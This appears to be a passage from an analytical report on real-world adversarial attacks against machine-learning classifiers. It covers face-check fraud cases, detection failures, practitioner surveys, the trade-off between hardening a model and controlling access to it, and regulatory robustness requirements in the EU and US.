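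In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) critically examined eight supposedly real-world cases. Most came from ATLAS, and the rest came from well-known papers that described their attacks as practical.

| Case | Who was behind it | Limits of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to malware to fool an antivirus product | Security researchers | They reported it, and the company responded |
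| Copy of a translation service | Academics | It covered one pair of languages out of thousands |
| Exposed data and code at a face recognition company | Outsiders who reported the leak | The cause was a badly configured server |
| Printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition | Academics | The patch itself attracts attention |
| Copy of a spam filter, used for a transfer attack | Security researchers | Other parts of the filter still worked |
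| False faces in a Chinese tax system | Criminals | Ordinary safeguards could have prevented much of it |
| Microsoft's alleged copying of Google search results | A competitor | Neither side needed machine learning |
| Sound that fools speaker verification | Academics | It seems to need a known room and a fixed distance |

Only the tax case involved criminals who made money by fooling a classifier, and they used false video rather than gradient-based methods. The cases are too few and too deliberately chosen to support a percentage. Raff and colleagues had already dropped ATLAS cases that lacked a second detailed source or relied only on human effort, so they may have excluded some crude but real attacks along with the doubtful ones.

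They conclude that most companies should try other safeguards before paying for a hardened model. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other companies' products. They expect hardening to become more worthwhile once a company has closed the easier routes, because attacking the model itself is then the easiest option left.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search, so it is not independent confirmation. The original searches also took place before AI agents could write a working attack for a few dollars, as they did in Carlini and colleagues' tests.

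A company might not recognise an optimised attack in its own logs. Evtimov and colleagues note that when a model behaves oddly, its owner often can't tell whether the input is new but genuine or an attack. For video, they suggest checking whether the model's classifications change from frame to frame, because the physical attacks they tried worked in some frames and failed in others. Until companies routinely look for such signs, the lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that criminals don't use these methods.

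### Criminals who got past face checks

Criminals have beaten face checks by presenting false faces. The classifier fails in a presentation attack, but in an injection attack the first failure is in the capture path, which carries the camera's image to the software.

The Chinese tax case is one of the best documented because it led to a prosecution in Shanghai. The criminals obtained photos of other people, turned them into moving faces that responded to the system's requests, and used the stolen identities to issue false invoices through a government system. News reports from 2021 described a hijacked phone camera, so the capture path failed before the face check accepted the fake faces. Raff and colleagues, citing a newspaper article, write that the criminals obtained $77 million. Other reports gave a similar sum as the total value of the false invoices, which is different from the amount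 the criminals kept.

In Brazil, federal police launched Operation Face Off in May 2025 against a group that had broken into accounts on gov.br, the government's platform for public services. Brownpipe reports five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants. According to *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (2025), a legal column in Correio Braziliense, the group got into about 3,000 accounts with deepfakes, simulated video and realistic masks. The masks must have fooled the liveness check, which is a classifier. It is unclear from public reports whether the simulated video reached the software through a camera or bypassed it.

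Besides gaining access to personal data, criminals used the false identities to take out loans through Meu INSS, the social security agency's app, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025). The newspaper describes animated faces that blinked, smiled and turned on request. It also mentions an October 2024 operation in which police in Brasília broke up a gang that specialised in getting into bank accounts. In July 2026, Diário do Nordeste's *Conheça golpe com 'deepfake' que burla biometria facial e abre contas falsas* (2026) reported that criminals were using victims' photos and data to get past face checks and open false accounts at digital banks.

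American evidence comes from reports that banks must file when they suspect a crime. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, issued an alert about deepfakes. It had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often altered or generated identity documents. Some criminals had opened accounts this way and used them to launder money from other frauds. FinCEN did not identify a common point of failure in the alert, because the fakes could have passed document software, a liveness check or a member of staff.

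FinCEN also found that banks often discovered the fakes only when they rechecked account-opening documents. The first check had recorded them as genuine customers. A bank that never rechecked its files would have had fewer fakes on record than a more careful competitor, even if its defences were worse.

### Age checks fooled by a game character

In July 2025, a new British law made many websites check that visitors were adults. Within days, users of the chat service Discord found that its face check, which was supposed to estimate the age of a live person, would accept a realistic adult character from a video game shown on a screen. Reporters at The Verge and other outlets confirmed it.

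The camera captured the image correctly, so it was the classifiers that failed. The liveness check didn't detect a picture on a screen, which is one of the oldest presentation attacks, and the age estimator then classified a drawn face as an adult's. The reports show that the attack worked at the time, but not how many children used it or how many tried it, failed and had to find another way in.

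### Weapon detectors in schools

Some schools screen students with walk-through gates that use sensors and AI to tell weapons from harmless metal objects. In October 2022, a student carried a knife with a seven-inch blade through a gate made by Evolv and stabbed another student with it. The US Federal Trade Commission described the incident in a 2024 complaint that accused Evolv of misleading schools about how well the product worked. Evolv settled the case. The classifier missed the knife, although the student may not have tried to fool it. The school could raise the gate's sensitivity to catch more knives, but higher settings also produced more false alarms over everyday objects.

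Gun detection software can also miss a weapon when the camera doesn't capture a usable image. In January 2025, a student shot and killed another at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had Omnilert's gun detection software on its cameras. The school district said the gunman was not close enough to a camera for the software to identify the gun, so a better model might have made no difference.

The opposite mistake, a false alarm, happened at Kenwood High School near Baltimore in October 2025. Omnilert's software flagged a 16-year-old student who was holding an empty crisp packet, and armed police handcuffed and searched him. The school district's security staff had reviewed the image, seen no gun and cancelled the alert. The false alarm still became dangerous because the principal did not realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support.

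Omnilert said its system had worked as intended because it had sent an image to people for a rapid check. That fairly describes the software's role. It also means that a school cannot judge the safety of the whole arrangement from the detector's false alarm rate, because that rate would have been the same if the cancellation had reached the principal in time.

### Vehicle recalls

Car companies in the United States have to report safety defects to the federal road safety regulator, so recalls are among the better documented failures. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has issued several recalls that involve objects its cars should have avoided or stopped for:

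| Date | Vehicles recalled | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole in Phoenix |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Cars drove past stopped school buses |

In the pole case, Waymo found that its software had assigned the pole a low damage score, so the car underestimated how serious a collision would be. The fault was in the software that used the detector's results, which fits Evtimov and colleagues' observation that weaknesses often arise where a system combines the outputs of its models. For the gates and chains, the recall lists the type of object but not whether the car failed to detect it or detected it and made a bad driving decision.

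In the school bus incident near Atlanta that prompted a federal investigation, the Waymo car first stopped and then drove round the front of the bus, which suggests a poor decision about when to proceed. Waymo said the car could not see the bus's flashing lights and stop sign from its position, so the view may also have been at fault. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes by late 2025 and said five of them came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

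None of these recalls involved an attacker. The number of vehicles in a recall is easy to misread because it counts every car that ran the software, not just the cars that made the mistake. Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, so it can calculate collisions per mile. Calculating how often a car fails when it meets a stopped school bus would also require the number of stopped school buses it met.

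### Why these records give no failure rate

The number of breaches that end up on record depends on three quantities:

recorded breaches = attempts × success rate × share of successes that someone discovers

Usually only the number of successful attacks is public. The 3,000 gov.br accounts could have come from 6,000 attempts with a 50% success rate or 300,000 attempts with a 1% success rate. If the police found only half of the accounts the group entered, both success rates would double. The 3,000 accounts are about one in 50,000 of the platform's more than 150 million users, but this is the share of users whom one group harmed and is very weak evidence of how well the face check works.

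Results also depend on who keeps the record. Police in Brasília logged 139 crimes involving manipulated images, video or video calls between January and July 2026, including 59 completed frauds and 23 attempted ones, according to Correio Braziliense's *Deepfake* (2026). The true success rate is almost certainly far lower than the 72% these figures imply (59 of 82), because people report a fraud when they have lost money and often ignore one that failed. Many of these crimes also did not involve fooling a classifier. In one scheme, criminals used fake videos of famous singers to sell an unlicensed supplement directly to the public.

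Companies that sell identity checks have the opposite bias, because they mainly count the attacks they recognise. Biometric Update's *Persona sees ‘fraud slop’ pale next to simple presentation attacks* reports that Persona, one of these companies, analysed just over 27 million fraudulent selfies from the first half of 2026. That total doesn't show how many Persona missed, which would be about 270,000 if it recognised 99% of all fraudulent selfies and about 3 million if it recognised 90%.

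The breakdown of the 27 million attacks still shows what attackers try. Presentation attacks made up 86.2% and injection attacks 10.3%. Only 23.5% contained AI-generated content, and the rest relied on older methods such as masks, paper and recordings. Persona has also found online markets that sell stolen personal details, documents and video selfies together for as little as $12, so criminals who buy them have little need to generate a video of the victim.

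Persona says that some fraud rings use bots to launch hundreds of thousands of low-quality attacks, and a single ring of that size could noticeably change these percentages. The breakdown also omits attacks that fooled the system completely, which are probably more sophisticated than average. One of the published comparisons seems to contain an error. Biometric Update repeats the claim that attackers are "194 percent more likely" to inject videos of real people than AI-generated ones. The report lists 2.8 million injection attacks, of which 952,000 used AI. If the rest showed real people, such videos were 1.94 times as common as AI-generated ones, or 94% more common.

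A shared vocabulary would make different companies' figures easier to compare. Singal (2026), in *Beyond 'deepfake'*, reports that Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo have published a classification of selfie fraud for this purpose. A bank cannot tell from the word "deepfake" alone whether to improve its liveness check or secure its capture path. Laboratories already test presentation and injection attacks separately for this reason.

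### How to read claims of steep growth

Vendors and officials often report that attacks have multiplied. Such a claim can be true while the defences are getting better, and breaches can rise at the same time. Suppose a bank's identity check faces 1,000 attacks in one year and 10,000 in the next, while the share that succeed falls from 2% to 1%:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
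| Attacks | 1,000 | 10,000 | +900% |
| Success rate | 2% | 1% | −50% |
| Breaches | 20 | 100 | +400% |
| Attacks stopped | 980 | 9,900 | +910% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that attacks have grown tenfold, that its product is twice as hard to beat, or that it stopped ten times as many criminals, even though the bank had five times as many breaches. To keep breaches at 20, the attackers' success rate would have had to fall to 0.2%. A bank comparing products should care most about the success rate, but its losses depend on the number of breaches and the cost of each.

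Folha de Pernambuco's *Operações contra crimes cibernéticos subiram de 300 para mais de mil* reports a Brazilian federal police agent's claim, made at a conference on electronic payments, that the use of deepfakes in the country grew by 830% between 2024 and 2025. That would put 2025 at 9.3 times the 2024 level, but the article gives neither total, so the rise could be from 10 cases to 93 or from 10,000 to 93,000. Successful attacks would also have risen 9.3-fold if the success rate had stayed the same, but would hardly have changed if it had fallen to about a ninth of its former level.

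Some of the growth may come from better detection. If there are 10,000 attacks a year and a vendor's software recognises 50% of them in the first year and 90% in the second, the vendor's count rises from 5,000 to 9,000. The vendor could then report an 80% increase in attacks, although the actual number had not changed. The count also rises when the vendor gains customers. A figure per 1,000 checks would remove the effect of new customers but not that of better detection.

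A company can better estimate how many attacks its system missed by auditing a random sample of the cases the system accepted. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits with careful labelling for every machine learning system, because they put an upper limit on the share of attacks in the incoming data. If investigators checked 3,000 randomly chosen accounts that had passed a bank's identity check and found no impostors, the true share among accepted accounts would probably be below 0.1%. That could still mean up to 1,000 impostors a year at a bank that opens a million accounts annually. The investigators would also need evidence that the original check did not use, such as a call to the supposed customer through a contact in older records, because a second look at the same convincing selfie could repeat the mistake.

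## What practitioners report and what rules require

People who build and run classifiers know about failures that are never reported to the police or the press. Surveys of these practitioners can also show how much access outsiders have to working systems, and that access determines which published attacks are possible. But practitioners can report only the attacks they notice and are free to discuss.

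### Early interviews at 28 organisations

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked 28 organisations how they protected their models. They interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each one. All 28 considered the security of their AI important. Three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer about their defences, and 22 of the other 25 organisations said they lacked the right tools. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

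When organisations were asked which attack would harm them most, ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, perhaps because none of them made cars or drones. Many security analysts also wrongly assumed that popular machine learning libraries already resisted attacks.

These answers describe awareness in 2020, not how often attacks occurred. The sample included ten cybersecurity organisations and no startups, and all 28 had fairly mature machine learning projects. A typical company at the time was probably even less prepared.

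### How many practitioners have seen an attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Their descriptions show that few of these cases were attacks on a model:

| What the participant described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
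| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Two of the three evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers had used spam to improve their chances. One of the 139 participants therefore described a clear case of deliberate evasion. If all nine vague replies also described attacks on models, the share of participants who had seen an attack of any kind on a model would rise from 3.6% to 10%.

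The count also missed at least one simple black-box attack, which a participant mentioned under a question about another subject. The participant said that users tried out different comments to learn what the company's spam and abuse filters would catch, then shared the results.

The researchers recruited from their own contacts and then messaged members of online communities, including one for users of a toolkit that tests models against attacks. They did not pay participants. People interested in attacks were probably more likely to take part, which would raise the reported share. Nine people declined because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them.

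Secrecy, by contrast, would lower the reported share. One person declined because of confidentiality, and others may have left out incidents their employers wanted to keep quiet. Unnoticed attacks could lower it even more. If only one in ten participants who had faced an attack on a model had noticed it, the true share would be 36% instead of 3.6%.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many attacks go unnoticed. In a later survey, the same group asked practitioners to rate their chance of noticing an attack from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50, with quartiles around 25 and 75, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use. Practitioners' stated concern is also an imperfect guide to the threat. In the 2022 survey, some participants were highly concerned about an attack the researchers had invented, although they rated the real ones as more relevant overall.

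Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, gathered 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new research. Many happened because an organisation had not followed ordinary security and privacy practices. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, note that practical standards for reporting such incidents still did not exist.

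The newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little about how often attacks occur. It covered 12 professionals recruited through a university's alumni message board and posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. The security result could easily be chance in such a small sample. The *p*-values were 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work experience, but a standard correction for the survey's six comparisons would require a value below about 0.008.

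### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities between April and July 2023, again without payment. Of the participants, 4.1% described a system that outsiders could attack with white-box methods, and 34.6% described one that outsiders could attack with black-box methods.

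The researchers also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need:

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

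The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a range that is rare in practice, and they recommend more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. Attacks that need 1,000 queries remain a risk, however, because they work on systems with higher limits or none, which about 24% of the practitioners described.

The survey probably understates attackers' access to banks' fraud models. It grouped a company's clients with its employees and counted only other people as outsiders. A criminal who opens an account is a client and can test the fraud model with real payments. Only about 13 participants (4.8%) worked in finance or insurance, too few for a separate estimate for banks.

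The researchers give a margin of error of about 6%, but that figure is calculated for a random sample and does not account for how participants were recruited or for the large share of Europeans and North Americans among them.

### Whether to harden the model or control access to it

Raff and colleagues use a simple cost model to support their advice that most companies should try ordinary controls first, such as limits on access, monitoring and human review. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that come from attackers, and *k* the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary mistake. Hardening is worthwhile if it lowers accuracy by less than

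*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

In the model, every attack fools the ordinary classifier, and the hardened one handles attacked inputs as well as any others. Both assumptions favour hardening. Even so, if *A* is 95%, *p* is 1% and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. In Bunzel's comparison of image classifiers, the average loss on CIFAR-10 was about 8 points.

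If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues accept that attacks on lenders can cost this much, because an honest borrower may repay money lent by mistake while a criminal may have moved it abroad. Their calculation therefore supports controls mainly where attacks are rare or do little financial damage.

Controls can also work against many kinds of attack, an advantage the formula leaves out. Locking an account after three failures hinders a caller with a cloned voice as much as one with an adversarial recording. Hardening a classifier against tiny pixel changes, by contrast, would not necessarily stop the crude tricks in the phishing-detector study, such as removing a logo.

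The argument against relying on controls is that attackers can avoid many of them. A query limit does not stop a transfer attack or a criminal with many accounts, who can make 1,000 queries by using 50 accounts with 20 attempts each. Human reviewers never see an attack that the model scores as safe. AI agents have made attacks cheaper, and a working attack may succeed thousands of times before monitoring detects it. Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on query limits because companies can easily change them.

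The case for hardening a model is strongest when attackers can practise unseen, for example on a rented car or a downloaded copy of a public model, provided the company first tests the hardening against changes an attacker could really make. Transfer attacks do much worse when the attacker has the wrong data or model design, as Alecci and colleagues found with photos, and hardened models still fail often. Both findings support relying on controls, but only weakly when attackers can practise this way.

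### Which rules set a pass mark

Rules for these systems differ in what they test and whether they set a number:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | Resilience to faults and attacks | None |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | US federal agencies' online identity services | Tests of face matching and liveness, and controls on injection | For matching and liveness, but not injection |
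| EU rules on payment authentication | Payment companies that want to skip an extra security step | A low rate of actual fraud | 0.01% to 0.13% for cards |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms that regulators select | A simulated attack at least every three years | None |
| US vehicle standard FMVSS 127 | Makers of new cars, from September 2029 as adopted | Automatic braking by day and night | No contact in the tests |
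| UN Regulation 155 | Carmakers in the EU, Japan and other countries | Cybersecurity tests | None |

### The EU AI Act's robustness duty

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act separates accidents from attacks, much as engineers do. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that paragraph 4 covers unintended errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers deliberate attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses. The article, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, names adversarial examples but requires measures against them only "where appropriate".

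The law requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 does not require them to include accuracy under attack, so a buyer could receive a figure that covers only ordinary inputs.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the law's details. Nolte and colleagues note that the law applies to whole systems, while most robustness research tests models alone. A good score on RobustBench therefore would not establish whether a system complies. The researchers also criticise the law for requiring "consistent" performance throughout a system's "lifecycle" without defining either term.

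None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They will apply to uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. These dates do not depend on when the standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

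A lender whose scoring system is already in service by then must comply only if it later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The high-risk list also leaves out many of the classifiers that criminals have most reason to attack. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces a version that includes credit scoring but excludes the detection of financial fraud. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidance applies this exclusion to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. ID-Pal, a company that sells identity checks, says in its blog post *The EU AI Act’s Invisible Clause* that the biometric category also excludes software used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Article 15 would thus normally apply to a bank's loan model but not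 to its card fraud model or selfie check. Separate vehicle laws cover cars, and lawmakers have to take Article 15 into account when they write new rules under those laws.

### Identity checks in the United States

The 2025 edition of NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, is binding on federal agencies, and many private companies also follow it. Under these guidelines, an identity service that compares faces may wrongly match at most one in 10,000 impostors and wrongly reject at most one in 100 genuine users.

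Remote services also need a liveness check that a laboratory has tested under ISO/IEC 30107-3. A system that accepted 15% of impersonation attacks would fail. An attack counts as accepted only if the fake passes the liveness check and matches the victim's face, so this rate is not directly comparable with APCER, which measures the liveness check alone.

For injection attacks, the guidelines require controls that make an image more likely to come from a genuine camera, such as software that looks for virtual cameras. The guidelines don't limit the share of injected videos that may get through. CEN/TS 18099 gives laboratories a way to measure that share, but an agency has to decide what result is good enough.

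### Payments and vehicles

Under EU payment rules, a payment company's actual fraud losses determine when it may skip the extra security step on low-risk online card payments. It may do so for a payment of up to €100 if fraud makes up no more than 0.13% of the value of such payments. The limit falls to 0.06% for payments of up to €250 and to 0.01% for those of up to €500.

These limits give companies a reason to stop attacks of any kind, including those researchers have not thought of. However, they cover only fraud that somebody discovers, and they do not restrict false alarms, so a company could meet them with a poor classifier by declining many legitimate payments.

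The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires selected financial firms to hire testers who imitate real attackers on live systems. The firm proposes which critical functions to include, and its regulator approves the choice. A test might include a fraud model, but the law does not require testers to use adversarial examples.

The US car safety standard FMVSS 127 turns a well-known edge case into a legal test. A car must stop for a pedestrian dummy without touching it, in both daylight and darkness. The standard also limits unnecessary braking, with two tests in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars.

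UN Regulation 155 covers deliberate attacks on vehicles. Carmakers have to assess the risks, protect the vehicle and show the approval authority that they have tested their protections sufficiently. The regulation does not specify a set of altered road signs to test against or a maximum success rate for attacks, so each carmaker has to justify why its tests were thorough enough.
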